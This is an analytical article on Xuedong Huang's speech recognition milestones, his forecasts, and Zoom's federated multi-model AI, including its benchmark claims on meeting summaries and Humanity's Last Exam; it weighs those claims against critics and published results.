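# Xuedong Huang on ChatGPT, large language models and the prospects for AGI

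## Huang's speech recognition work and forecasts before ChatGPT

Xuedong Huang (黄学东) is a Chinese-American computer scientist who spent three decades at Microsoft and became chief technology officer of Zoom in 2023. He took up speech recognition as a graduate student at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wanting a better way to enter Chinese than a Western keyboard, and left in 1987 to finish his doctorate at the University of Edinburgh, as he told the Association for Computing Machinery, ACM (2017). He received the degree in 1989, joined the faculty of Carnegie Mellon University in 1990 and moved to Microsoft in 1993, according to *Xuedong Huang*, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' profile. He founded Microsoft's speech group, left speech work after 2004 and spent time on the Bing search engine. He returned around 2016 to lead both speech and language work, and later became chief technology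 officer of Azure AI, Microsoft's cloud AI business.

Much of what Huang has said publicly since 2022 concerns large language models (LLMs). Developers train these neural networks on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then tune them to follow instructions. ChatGPT runs on an LLM. People often ask whether such models lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though there is no agreed test for it. Huang came to these questions from speech research, where researchers score their systems' performance, and his forecasts in that field were specific enough to check.

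The score is the word error rate. It counts the words that a recogniser substitutes (S), deletes (D) and inserts (I), and divides the total by the number of words actually spoken (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

If someone says "we go to the lake with them in the summer" and the machine writes "we go to a lake with them in summer time", it has replaced the first "the" with "a", dropped the second "the" and added "time". Three errors in ten words make a word error rate of 30%. "Human parity" means matching people's score on a specific test, and most of the argument below depends on how the people were measured.

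### The Switchboard result of 2016

Switchboard is a collection of recorded telephone calls that speech researchers have used as a benchmark since the 1990s. The usual test set, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology assembled in 2000, has two parts of about 21,000 words each. Strangers discuss an assigned topic in the Switchboard part, while friends and relatives talk freely in the CallHome part, which is harder to follow.

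For years researchers had put the human error rate on conversational speech at 4%. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), a team that included Huang, could trace that figure only to a "personal communication", so they measured human error themselves for *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*. Microsoft already sent recordings to a commercial transcription firm every week, and one week the researchers added the test set without comment. One person transcribed the recordings, and a second listened again and corrected the transcript. The transcribers heard the same short clips as the machine, from one side of the call at a time, which separated the voices but also removed context. Their error rate was 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome.

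The system used several acoustic networks, each of which estimated which speech sounds were present. Some were convolutional networks, which pick out local patterns in the sound, and others were recurrent networks, which carry information along a sequence. A decoder combined those estimates with a simple language model, built on counts of short word sequences, to produce the 500 most likely transcripts of each utterance. Neural language models then rescored the 500, some processing the words forwards and some backwards. Finally, the system lined up the candidates from the different acoustic models and took a weighted vote on each word. In Xconomy's *The Journey to a Machine That Transcribes Speech as Well as Humans*, Huang put the total at ten networks, six for sound and four for words.

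Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, reported error rates on Switchboard of between 6.4% and 7.7% for the individual subsystems and 5.8% when their outputs were combined by voting. Adding neural language models to a system with one of the acoustic networks cut its error rate from 8.6% to 6.6%. These models were small forerunners of the LLM. Like LLMs, they learned to predict the next word (or, running backwards, the previous one), but from roughly 80 million words of text.

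In October 2016, Microsoft first announced a word error rate of 5.9% for both people and the machine, and Huang called the result "an historic achievement" (SiliconANGLE, 2016). In the revised paper, the machine did slightly better than people, with 5.8% against 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.0% against 11.3% on CallHome. The Switchboard gap is about 21 words out of 21,000. Stolcke and Droppo, both members of the team, found no statistically significant difference between the two.

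### The dispute over the human baseline

Researchers at IBM thought 5.9% was a high error rate for people. Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, had the transcription company Appen repeat the measurement more carefully. Three transcribers worked independently, playing the audio three or four times, and a fourth, senior transcriber checked their work. The best of the three had a final error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome, compared with 5.5% and 10.3% for IBM's own recogniser. By this measure nobody had reached parity, though it was close on Switchboard. On CallHome, IBM called it "a distant dream". The IBM team also noticed that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appear in the training data, so a recogniser could have memorised their voices.

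Stolcke and Droppo answered both points. IBM's transcribers knew about the experiment and made 12 to 18 listening passes between them, and IBM then reported the result of whichever transcriber scored best on the test. More people and more passes would lower the human error rate further, with no obvious place to stop, and Microsoft had wanted to compare its system with ordinary commercial transcription. As for memorised voices, Microsoft's system did make fewer errors on the familiar speakers (5.9%) than on the four unfamiliar ones (7.5%). But the human transcribers, who had not trained on any of the speakers, showed nearly the same gap, 6.0% against 7.7%, so those four people are apparently harder to understand. The argument is clever but thin, since it rests on four speakers.

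They also tested whether the machine's errors differed from those of human transcribers. For the most part, both got the same short words wrong, except that the recogniser often mistook a hesitation ("uh") for an acknowledgement ("uh-huh"). At a speech conference, visitors who saw the two transcripts side by side identified the human one in 188 of 353 tries (53%), not significantly better than guessing.

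Microsoft's claim holds up for routine paid transcription, which is what it measured. IBM's result weakens the claim more on CallHome, where the gap between 11.3% and 6.8% is too wide for a little extra diligence to explain, although Stolcke and Droppo suggest that hearing whole conversations may have helped IBM's transcribers.

Huang accepted the stricter target, and in a post for Microsoft Research (2017) that August he announced that a new version had reached 5.1% on Switchboard. By 2019 he was describing the result more generously, saying that the system had outperformed "all four teams combined". IBM had used four individuals rather than four teams, and Microsoft had matched, not beaten, the 5.1% that came from one individual's checked work.

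He was more careful about what a Switchboard score meant in practice. He told Xconomy that the parity system did not run in real time and did badly with several speakers, distant microphones or background noise. In Synced's *Q&A With Microsoft Chief Speech Scientist Xuedong Huang* (2018), first published in Chinese in September 2017, he called the result "only a tiny milestone" and said that speech recognition as a whole was far from solved. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) describes a further difficulty: recognition of conversational speech can only be scored against transcripts written by other people, who also make mistakes.

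Products lagged behind the research system. In *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) ran commercial services on the Switchboard test in early 2022. Microsoft's Azure service had a word error rate of 8.6% under the original answer key, more than four years after Huang's 5.1%. Part of the difference comes from the set-up, since research systems receive calls already cut into utterances, while the service had to process whole five-minute recordings, uncut as customers' calls are.

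### The 2017 forecast and what happened to it

Huang's forecasts shortened quickly. In *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, published in January 2014, Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014) expected speech recognition to match people in everyday situations, and to pass the Turing test, within 40 years. By December 2015 he was telling a reporter that computers would be as good as humans at recognising spoken words "in the next four to five years". Business Insider's *Microsoft built technology that's better than a human at understanding a conversation* (2016) recalled that remark when the parity result arrived ten months later. Even by IBM's stricter baseline, parity on Switchboard came about two years earlier than he had forecast. He admitted to Xconomy that he had "totally underestimated" progress over his career, and declined to predict when machines would understand speech.

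In July 2017, an ACM interviewer asked Huang about two of his claims, that speech recognition had improved by 20% a year for 20 years and that computers would match people at understanding speech within a few years. Huang replied that errors had fallen by around 15 to 20% each year relative to the year before, which he attributed to better machine learning algorithms, more realistic training data and more computing power. He said he was "confident that my prediction will be realistic for a number of years to come". He did not say which of the two claims he meant, but only the one about the rate of improvement included a specific figure for progress.

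If the error rate had fallen by 15% a year from 5.8% in 2016, it would have reached about 2.6% after five years (5.8 × 0.85⁵). At 20% a year, it would have reached about 1.9% (5.8 × 0.80⁵). The best published result by then was 4.3%, which Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury of IBM reported in *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* (2021). Faria and colleagues still listed it as the best a year later.

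| Result | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft system, 2016 (Xiong and colleagues) | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM system, March 2017 (Saon and colleagues) | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| IBM system, May 2021 (Tüske and colleagues) | 4.3% | 6.8% |
| Huang's rate applied to the 2016 scores, for 2021 | 1.9–2.6% | 3.6–4.9% |
| Best human transcriber, IBM's measurement | 5.1% | 6.8% |

Errors fell by about 6% a year on Switchboard over that period and by about 10% a year on CallHome, which was real progress but well short of 15%. The decline on CallHome was enough for IBM's system to match the best human transcriber on a task that had been the distant dream.

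The older Switchboard results should have been a warning. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) gives error rates of 43% for 1995, 15.2% for 2004 and 8.0% for 2015. The drop from 43% to Microsoft's 5.8% averages roughly 9% a year, though the test sets differ. The rate of improvement reached about 20% a year only in the last year and a half, when the error rate fell from 8.0% to 5.8%. Huang had the whole field in mind, including its successive tests, but on Switchboard he was extrapolating from a period of unusually fast progress.

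In Huang's defence, the benchmark was becoming less useful. Tüske and colleagues thought their system had practically reached its limit. They attributed the system's lead over human transcribers to familiar speakers, settings tuned on the test itself and perhaps an overestimate of human error. Faria and colleagues then hired a linguist to correct the reference transcripts, which, for instance, always had "I am" even where the speaker said "I'm". With those corrections and some more lenient scoring rules, the error rate for the same IBM system's output fell from 4.6% to 2.3%.

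That figure falls within Huang's range, but it does not confirm his forecast, because the recogniser had not improved and the same changes would also have lowered the 2016 score. The changes do suggest that 1.9% may have been unattainable under the old scoring, however good the recogniser.

### From "perceptive" to "cognitive" AI

Huang distinguished transcribing speech from understanding it. In 2017 he told Synced that computers could reach human level in perception within a few years, but that a "huge gap" remained in cognition, where people use context, gestures and eye movements to work out what a speaker means. He told ACM that the state of language understanding resembled a letter T, with broad but shallow search engines as the bar and deep but narrow specialised chatbots as the stem. No system was both broad and deep.

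In May 2019, on the podcast of Microsoft Research (2019), he drew his fullest distinction between perceptive intelligence, the ability to see, hear and smell, and cognitive intelligence, the ability to reason, learn and acquire knowledge. He said that most breakthroughs so far had been in perceptive intelligence and that machines were still far behind people in cognitive intelligence. He placed translation between the two. He put CoQA, a test in which a system reads a passage and answers a chain of linked questions about it ("How old was he then?"), a little closer to cognition.

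By then Microsoft had claimed parity on both tasks, each time sooner than Huang expected. His team had allowed five years for translating Chinese news into English and took less than one. He cautioned that the test went sentence by sentence and that a human translator with the whole paragraph does better. The team had allowed two years for CoQA and again finished early, building on Google's language model BERT.

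Huang said that he thought machines would reach the cognitive milestone but did not know when, and that it "could take fifty years". This is the nearest he came in those years to putting a date on human-level AI. He imagined a system that could converse in 300 languages and finish the PhD courses in every subject, which is more than any one person can do. In the short term, he worried that AI was not good enough. His long-term worry was that people would come to depend on such an assistant and absorb its biases without noticing.

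In October 2020 Huang proposed an approach called XYZ-code in Microsoft Research's *A holistic representation toward integrative AI*. X stands for text in one language, Y for sound or images, and Z for many languages. He wanted to train models in advance on all three together, with one shared internal representation, so that what they learn from one kind of data carries over to the others. A child who sees a picture of an apple beside the word "apple" learns in roughly this way. Huang thought this could produce a leap in AI capabilities if the models could also draw on outside sources of knowledge.

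He gave evidence for the separate parts but did not show one model doing all of it. A model that learned from images and word tags together had beaten people on a test of captioning unfamiliar objects. Training on whole language families had improved translation for languages with fewer than a million sentences of training data, because related languages share so much.

The post mentions GPT-3, which OpenAI released that same year, only in passing, alongside BERT, as an example of progress on X. Huang expected more from the combination. He was still working on it in May 2022, when he co-authored *i-Code* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2022), which describes a framework for training on vision, speech and language together. Six months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which at first handled only text.

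## What Huang said about large language models after ChatGPT, 2022 to 2024

ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, according to Microsoft's *What's new in Azure Data & AI*, and by spring 2023 Microsoft's cloud customers could build on ChatGPT and try a preview of GPT-4, OpenAI's more capable model. Huang was then chief technology officer of Azure AI, and the podcast notes for AI and the Future of Work's *XD Huang, CTO at Zoom* credit him with helping to ship the service. He made his fullest comments on large language models after moving to Zoom in mid-2023, in essays for the company's blog and in interviews in English, nearly always while explaining a Zoom product.

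Huang said much more about what LLMs cost and how to get reliable work out of them than about where they might lead. The faults he found were practical. He said LLMs were expensive, learned mostly from English text, and were prone to bias and to hallucination, which means producing plausible but false statements. In November 2023 he called the pace of innovation in his first six months at Zoom "particularly astounding". In 2019 he had said that machines might take fifty years to reach the cognitive milestone, but his two main essays on Zoom's AI do not return to that question or mention AGI.

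### How the federated system works

Zoom responded to these faults with "federated AI", its name for using several companies' models together with its own. This differs from federated learning, which trains one model on data held in many places. Huang said in McClure's *Zoom Leadership* (2024), a promotional interview, that he had "conceived and pushed our AI strategy". But at least the name predates his time at Zoom, since Zoom (2023) announced a "federated approach" in March 2023, when he was still at Microsoft.

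He explained the design in *Zoom CTO deep dive* (2023), an essay published that November. Zoom was using its own LLM, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Anthropic's Claude 2, and it could add newer models as they appeared. When a user wants a meeting summary, for example, the system first gives the job to a cheap model that suits the task. A separate program, the Z-Scorer, then estimates the quality of the result. If the score is good enough, the user gets that summary. Otherwise the system calls a more advanced model, which builds on the first attempt.

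Chenguang Zhu, Zoom's AI science lead, gave more details in a slide presentation three months later. Zhu (2024) explained in *Zoom AI Companion Strategy* that developers traditionally test several models and choose the one with the best average result, whereas Zoom wanted to pick the best model for each request, at least approximately. The Z-Scorer is itself a trained model. The chain can have more than two LLMs, each stronger and more expensive than the one before, and each with its own passing score. Zhu estimated that the first model handles about 90% of the traffic and the second about 9%, which presumably leaves about 1% for any later models.

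The savings are easy to see with some made-up prices. Say the cheap model costs 1 unit per request and the strong one 20. Every request goes to the cheap model, and the system passes on 10% of them:

average cost = 1 + (0.10 × 20) = 3

Using the strong model for everything would cost 20, so the chain saves 85%, ignoring the cost of the scorer.

Huang reported an even larger saving. On one task, Zoom's system cost less than 6% as much as GPT-4-32k, a version of GPT-4 for long inputs. A two-model chain cannot save that much if 10% of requests go on to GPT-4-32k, because those requests alone would cost 10% of the full price. Either fewer requests reached GPT-4-32k or the chain included a cheaper model in between. If the first of three models cost 3% as much as GPT-4-32k and the second 20%, and if 10% of requests reached the second and 1% reached GPT-4-32k, the average cost would be 3% + 2% +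 1% = 6%. These prices are also invented, but the traffic shares match Zhu's.

Quality and cost both depend on the scorer. A higher passing score sends more requests to the expensive model, which improves quality but raises the bill. When the scorer passes a bad summary, the user receives it without a check by a stronger model. Hallucinations are a particular problem because an invented detail can look as convincing as a real one.

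### Zoom's tests against GPT-4

In the November essay, Huang gave the federated system a quality rating of 99%, against 93% for GPT-3.5 Turbo on its own. The cost below 6% was for meeting summaries in 32 languages other than English, where he reported 97% of GPT-4-32k's quality. Because most LLMs learn mainly from English, Zoom translated each transcript into English with its own translation models and used both the translation and the original.

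These percentages are relative to GPT-4, which, according to Zhu, was also the judge. That may have lowered Zoom's scores, if GPT-4 rated writing like its own more highly. But GPT-4 would also tend to miss the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. A score of 99% therefore means that GPT-4 rated the two systems' answers almost equal in quality, not that 99% of the answers were right.

Huang also used GPT-4-32k as a stand-in for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office work. He acknowledged under his charts that Copilot combined GPT-4 with other components, including Microsoft Graph, which gives it access to an organisation's files and messages. The tests are therefore weak evidence of how Zoom's assistant compared with Copilot.

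By March 2024 Huang was claiming that Zoom's AI had beaten GPT-4 at summarizing meetings. For *Zoom’s federated AI approach delivers the best quality results* (2024), Zoom had human judges pick the most accurate summary without knowing which system wrote it. Huang reported that Zoom's AI made over 20% fewer errors than GPT-4 in recaps of English meetings and over 60% fewer in "next steps", the list of follow-up tasks.

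Blind human judging is clearly better than asking GPT-4 to judge. But Huang gave only relative reductions, and a 20% reduction could mean a fall from ten errors to eight or from one to 0.8. He also did not say what the better summaries cost to produce.

It is also hard to tell how much combining the models helped. In English, Zoom combined its own model with Anthropic's newly released Claude 3 and compared the pair with GPT-4 alone. Huang reported no result for Claude 3 alone, so it may account for most of the pair's performance. The Japanese test is more informative because GPT-4 was on both sides of the comparison. Zoom's model combined with GPT-4 did better than GPT-4 alone.

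The November tests used Zoom's internal meetings. Eric Yuan, Zoom's founder and chief executive, later told Fortune that the company also trained its AI on internal meetings (Goldman, 2024, *Zoom’s future isn’t video, it’s AI for work, says CEO Eric Yuan*). Even if no meeting appeared in both sets, a model trained on Zoom employees' meetings has an advantage when summarising more of them. IBM's researchers had raised a similar worry about the familiar voices in Switchboard.

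### Committees of models

In the March essay, Huang also argued that using several models improves reliability. He said Zoom used a "committee" of LLMs, including Claude 3, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, to improve its own model and reduce hallucinations and bias. He reasoned that different LLMs are unlikely to hallucinate the same mistake, so Zoom could look for consistent answers and give outliers less weight.

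If two models independently produce fabrications in 5% of summaries each, both will do so on the same summary only 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05), and the fabrications would probably differ. But LLMs from different companies are trained on much of the same text, and a garbled passage in a transcript could cause errors in all of them. A bias shared by every model in the committee will not show up as an outlier either.

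Huang had seen this method used in speech recognition, where voting among networks gave Microsoft's 2016 system a modest gain. That system ran all of its networks on every utterance to get the best possible score, while Zoom's chain of models is designed to avoid running the expensive ones whenever possible.

### Scale, data and borrowed models

Huang did not think a company needed the biggest model or one built from scratch. In Meta's *Zoom leverages Llama in its federated approach to AI* (2024), he described how Zoom adapted Llama, Meta's openly available LLM, to particular tasks by training it further on a high-quality internal dataset, a step called post-training. Combined with some closed models, the adapted Llama outperformed much larger closed models on the tasks Zoom needed, and it cost less. Zoom also used Llama to generate training examples for its other models. Smita Hashim, Zoom's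 chief product officer, told Computer Weekly that not every task requires a massive LLM.

Huang estimated that training a model of Llama's quality independently might take thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips developers use to train LLMs. Zoom's small, cheap system depended on a large training run that Meta had already paid for, so his example is limited evidence about scale. Huang welcomed Meta's decision to let others use the model, and said the spirit of open source creates a more level playing field in the industry.

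After the large training run, good data for the task was scarce, and Zoom could not simply use its customers' calls. In 2023 it had changed its terms of service, and many people read the new terms as allowing this. After the backlash, Zoom promised not to train its own or anyone else's models on customers' audio, video, chats or similar content. Yuan told Goldman that the company relied on its own meetings, data gathered with outside vendors and some purchased data.

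### Who gets to use the tools

In September 2023, Zoom announced that paid accounts would include AI Companion, the assistant that runs on the federated system, at no additional cost (Zoom, 2023). Each summary has an inference cost, the computing cost of answering a request with a trained model. Zoom bore that cost itself, so it had more reason than most companies to keep it low.

Huang presented the same policy as a matter of fairness in a conversation with Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, at Zoom's Work Transformation Summit. Business Today's *Zoom CTO answers 3 big questions about AI* (January 2024) reported the conversation. Thompson asked whether AI would make the world more or less equal. Huang replied that in a typical meeting, executives may have assistants to take notes while junior staff take their own, but with AI everybody can get a summary.

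Huang replied that price could undo this. The technology chief of a larger corporation had told him that the company bought AI licences only for its executives, because of the cost. "This creates more inequality and even resentment," Huang said, according to Zoom's account of the talk. He added that equality is "multidimensional", and that translation can help people who do not share a language work together. *Reimagine collaboration in an AI-powered world*, a summary of the talk that AI Companion helped write, reports that he offered the federated approach as the way around high computing costs.

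The story about the licences is second-hand and concerns one unnamed company, but it is plausible because per-user fees give employers a reason to ration access. Zoom's policy removes that reason only for organisations that already pay for Zoom. Thompson had asked about the whole world, and free meeting summaries for office workers cover only a small part of it.

According to Worth, Huang said at the Techonomy 24 conference that AI could let technology companies compete on more equal terms and might shorten the working week from five days to four. Yuan made a similar prediction about the four-day week to Goldman and denied that jobs were at risk. Whether workers get the extra day off depends on their employers, who could instead respond to higher productivity by employing fewer people.

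### Conversation and buttons

ChatGPT made typing to a machine the standard way to use an LLM. Huang wanted to combine conversational AI with the older graphical user interface of windows, menus and buttons, and he called the combination "AUI". He introduced it on Nvidia's podcast soon after Zoom's annual conference in October 2024. According to Black's summary of the podcast, *Zoom’s AI-First Transformation to Boost Business Productivity, Collaboration*, the purpose was to make collaboration smoother. Huang also discussed combining the two kinds of interface on the podcast Everyday AI.

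A button is quicker than a sentence for muting a microphone, but it is easier to ask what a meeting decided about the budget than to look for the answer in a menu, since no designer can provide a menu item for every question. Huang had told McClure that generative AI let companies rebuild their applications around AI "instead of bolting AI onto existing applications", and an interface of this kind would be one way to do it.

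### The analysts' objections

Two of the analysts Goldman interviewed in October 2024 doubted that the federated approach would protect Zoom from its much larger rivals in office software. Daniel Newman of the Futurum Group, a research firm, said that using multiple models would quickly become "table stakes", the minimum needed to compete. Microsoft, Google and Amazon could all use open models such as Llama or license closed ones. "That's a design choice," he said. Dan Ives of Wedbush Securities thought Zoom could suffer from not having its own frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general models available. He was otherwise fairly optimistic because so many people already had Zoom installed.

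Yuan argued that Zoom could choose the best model for each feature from four sources (its own models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta) instead of relying on one. He said Zoom's meeting summaries were "much more accurate than any of our competitors", and that Microsoft and Google had too many other things to attend to.

Newman's objection is harder to answer. In March, Huang had contrasted Zoom with providers "tied to specific LLMs", citing Copilot's reliance on GPT-4 and Google's on Gemini. But Microsoft and Google had chosen to rely on those models, and nothing prevented them from choosing differently. They also had more reason to copy Huang's design the better it worked. Reproducing Zoom's scorer and specially trained models would take longer than signing a licensing deal, but companies of that size had the means to do it.

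Zoom had a better answer to Ives. By late 2024 it was running its own models first, on infrastructure it controlled, and using outside models only when its own could not handle a request, according to Computer Weekly's *How Zoom is charting its course towards an AI-first platform*. This limits how much Zoom's costs rise if a supplier raises its prices. In the three-model example above, doubling the price of GPT-4-32k would raise Zoom's average cost only from 6% to 7% of that model's original price. Zoom still needed other companies' models for its hardest requests, however. Customers could choose a "Zoom-only" mode that kept their data away from outside providers, but then difficult requests could not go to those providers' models.

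Huang had a commercial interest in showing that several cheaper models could match one expensive model. He was responsible for Zoom's AI business as well as its technology, and Zoom had no frontier model, charged nothing extra for its AI and had invested in Anthropic, one of its suppliers. The cost argument still holds if the price gap is large and the scorer is reliable, because anyone can check the arithmetic. The quality claims are weaker because they rely on Zoom's own tests, and Zoom had commissioned even the outside study that Huang cited in March, by the research firm GigaOm. In *Zoom AI sets new state-of-the-art benchmark on Humanity's Last Exam* (December 2025), he reported a record for the federated system on a test that Zoom had not written.

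## Small models, agents and the Humanity's Last Exam result, 2025

In 2025 Huang's attention moved from meeting summaries to AI agents, systems in which a model plans and takes several steps, using software tools, to complete a task. Huang (2025) wrote in a February 19 essay, *How we're preparing for the next era of AI*, that AI had so far relied on LLMs to respond to users' prompts, and that an agent should instead be "an extension of ourselves and our objectives". While a chatbot can suggest how to word a meeting invitation, an agent would check everyone's calendars, book the time, draft the agenda and later pass the follow-up tasks to the right people.

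Huang thought an agent needed to reason and plan, remember what had worked before, act through software tools, and hand parts of the job to other agents. "It's about task completion," he said in an interview for FutureCIO's *Zoom CTO* later that year.

### The case for small models

Huang expected small language models to be "the backbone of our AI agents". Such models are cheap to run, and developers often tune them for a narrow task. An agent may call a model dozens of times to finish one job, so small differences in price or speed per call add up. Huang also argued that Zoom could tune each agent's model precisely for its part of the work.

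Zoom had trained such a model from scratch on 6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in several languages. The model has 2 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Training took about 30 days on 256 Nvidia H100 chips. Huang had estimated that a model of Llama's quality might need thousands of chips.

In January the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed investors with a model reportedly built for only $5.6 million. CX Today's *Did DeepSeek Just Transform Enterprise AI* covered the response of Eric Yuan, Zoom's chief executive. Huang did not mention DeepSeek in his essay the following month.

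Zoom adapted the small model as it had adapted Llama, by post-training it on examples of a particular task. One such task, which Huang called "slot decoding", turns a user's command into something software can act on. From "book half an hour with Mei on Tuesday", the model has to extract the action (book a meeting), the person (Mei), the length (30 minutes) and the day (Tuesday). Each training example pairs a command with the correct result, and training adjusts the parameters to make that result more likely. The model has already learned a good deal about language, so it needs relatively few examples. Zoom used 2 billion tokens of machine-generated text for its agent tasks and 11.5 billion for translation, about 0.03% and 0.2% of the original training data. One base model can therefore be adapted to many tasks with little further training. Larger models take more effort to customise. "It's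 just hard to steer a bigger ship," Huang said in VentureBeat's *Inside Zoom's AI evolution*.

In Zoom's own tests, the untuned model did better than others of its size on general knowledge and reasoning, but worse than OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. After tuning, it beat GPT-4o-mini at slot decoding. It also improved significantly at translation across 14 language pairs, as measured by COMET-22, an automatic quality score. But GPT-4o-mini was OpenAI's budget model, and Zoom compared its own tuned model with an untuned version of it. The result supports only the claim that a tuned small model can beat a cheap general one at a narrow task.

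The small model handles a narrower range of requests. It has less room to store facts, and tuning it for calendar commands does not help with a request that nobody anticipated. These limits matter more for agents than for chatbots because errors accumulate across steps. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, a ten-step task succeeds only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). At 99% per step, the figure is about 90%. Tuning could plausibly make that difference on routine steps, but a single unusual step can still cause the whole task to fail.

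Zoom always used larger models alongside its small ones. According to VentureBeat, its 2-billion-parameter model took the first pass at a request and a larger model completed it. In October, Zoom (2025) announced that it would send complex reasoning to a new 49-billion-parameter model, which it had built on Nvidia's openly available Nemotron models. Huang said that Nvidia's chips and software had increased Zoom's speed and "enhanced lower-cost model decision making". So the small models handled routine work, while reasoning, which Huang had listed first among an agent's abilities, went to a model almost 25 times as large.

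Customised agents also need a company's own information, such as its personnel policies. Huang told FutureCIO that firms' reluctance to share data with AI was the "number one challenge", and compared such firms to patients who keep things from their doctor. He said he kept a daily work diary in Zoom's assistant and asked it how he could lead better. Huang had an interest in persuading firms to share their data, since Zoom sold the customisation as a paid upgrade. He said that a customer's data would not leave its network.

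He also wanted a person to stay in control because AI still hallucinated, and said employees needed the judgement to tell good output from gibberish. That is in tension with his February description of agents that "autonomously pursue goals". Employees save little time if they have to check every step, but if they check only the end result, they may find a mistake after the agent has acted on it.

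### The exam and Zoom's method

Speaking to FutureCIO, Huang quoted a Chinese proverb to explain the merits of using several models: three cobblers working together can equal Zhuge Liang, a famous strategist of the Three Kingdoms period. In December 2025 he had a result on Humanity's Last Exam to support the idea.

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects, including mathematics, the natural sciences and the humanities. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, created it with the data company Scale AI, and experts around the world wrote the questions. The two organizations wanted a harder test because LLMs were already scoring above 90% on popular ones such as MMLU, one of the tests Huang had used for his small model (*Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). Nature later published the paper as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

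Every question is multiple-choice or has a short answer, so grading can be automated, and the score is the percentage of correct answers. Some questions include images, and scores on the full exam are generally lower than on the 2,158 text-only questions. Systems that can use tools such as web search also have an advantage over those that cannot, so scores are comparable only under the same conditions.

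On December 10, Huang announced that Zoom had scored 48.1% on the full exam, beating the 45.8% of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with tools, a difference of nearly 60 questions. Huang called the method "explore–verify–federate". Several models generate answers with their reasoning, critique one another's reasoning and revise their own. A final verification stage then uses all of this output to select the answer most likely to be right. Huang said the system focused on the most promising lines of reasoning instead of generating very long ones.

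Suppose two models answer a chemistry question about how many forms a molecule can take, and one gives six while the other gives eight. A vote between only two models cannot settle the disagreement. But if the second model identifies a pair of mirror images missing from the first model's count, the first can check and correct it. The verifier can then assess that argument as well as the two numbers. The method goes further in this respect than Microsoft's 2016 speech system, whose networks voted on each word but could not respond to one another.

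Huang described the exam as "a crucial metric for measuring AI's progress toward human-level performance" on hard intellectual tasks, but did not mention AGI. In 2019 he had imagined a machine that could finish the PhD courses in every subject, a challenge the exam resembles. But the exam contains only short questions with known answers. Subbarao Kambhampati, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, doubts that any fixed test can capture what matters about human intelligence. In the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, he points instead to people's ability to "tackle previously unimaginable questions".

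### The further results of December 29

Huang (2025), in *Zoom AI*, an essay published on December 29, reported that Zoom's exam score had risen to 53.0% with OpenAI's new GPT-5.2. He also reported that Zoom scored 76.3% on DeepSearchQA, which Google had released on December 11, while the previous best, Google's Gemini Deep Research agent, had scored 66.1%. DeepSearchQA's tasks cover 17 fields and require an agent to search in several steps and compile a complete list of answers.

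Huang's tables also list the models behind each score, so readers can compare the combination with its component models. The single-model exam scores below come from *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, a public ranking that Zoom maintains.

| Test | OpenAI model alone | Gemini 3 Pro alone | Zoom's combination | Gain over the better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, December 10 | 35.2% (GPT-5) | 45.8% | 48.1% | 2.3 points |
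| Humanity's Last Exam, December 29 | 45.5% (GPT-5.2) | 45.8% | 53.0% | 7.2 points |
| DeepSearchQA | 59.4% (GPT-5) | 56.6% | 76.3% | 16.9 points |

The gain was smallest where one model was much weaker than the other. It was largest on DeepSearchQA, perhaps because two agents searching separately find different items and can pool them.

In the first announcement, Huang had described a system that combined Zoom's small models with outside models, and he had praised the small models' speed and low cost. The tables in his second essay list only OpenAI's and Google's models, so they provide little evidence on whether small models make a good basis for agents. Zoom's original federated design saved money by calling an expensive model only when a cheap one fell short, whereas the system in these tables ran two expensive models on the same question. Huang wrote that it suited uses where reliability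 matters more than latency, the time a user waits for an answer, and that Zoom was still working on the latency.

### The critics and Huang's answer

In *Zoom AI smashes the world's best AI models to ace Humanity's Last Exam*, Griffin (2026) collected reactions to the first announcement. Max Rumpf, an AI engineer who says he has trained leading language models, objected that Zoom had "strung together API calls" to other companies' models, meaning that its software sent them questions over the internet. He accused Zoom of obscuring in its social media post that it had not trained the model. He called using several models "actually quite smart", but thought Zoom's customers would care much more about finding things in call transcripts, a problem that the best LLMs had not solved.

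Ryan Pream, founder of Exoria AI, was harsher and dismissed the result as "just noise" from a harness around someone else's LLM. Hongcheng Zhu, a developer (not Zoom's Chenguang Zhu), defended it by comparing it to Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, where entrants know they have to combine models to win.

Huang's blog announcement partly answers the charge of taking credit, because in it he thanked OpenAI, Google and Anthropic by name and said that their work "makes our breakthroughs possible". On December 29 he came closer to answering Pream, though without naming any critics, when he wrote that the system was "not just an ordinary ensemble" (a group of models whose outputs are combined) but "a scalable reasoning system". He said Zoom's innovation was connecting the best models instead of building another large one, with an emphasis on reliability and orchestration "over raw scale".

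Rumpf's point about customers is harder to answer. Huang had written on December 10 that the result had "immediate implications" for users, including more accurate meeting summaries, but he offered no test of summaries. Knowing more about chemistry would do little to help the system identify who had agreed to do a task in a meeting. In his second essay, Huang attributed the results to Zoom's research environment and noted that some of the models might still be in testing for use in the product.

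### Combining models and improving them

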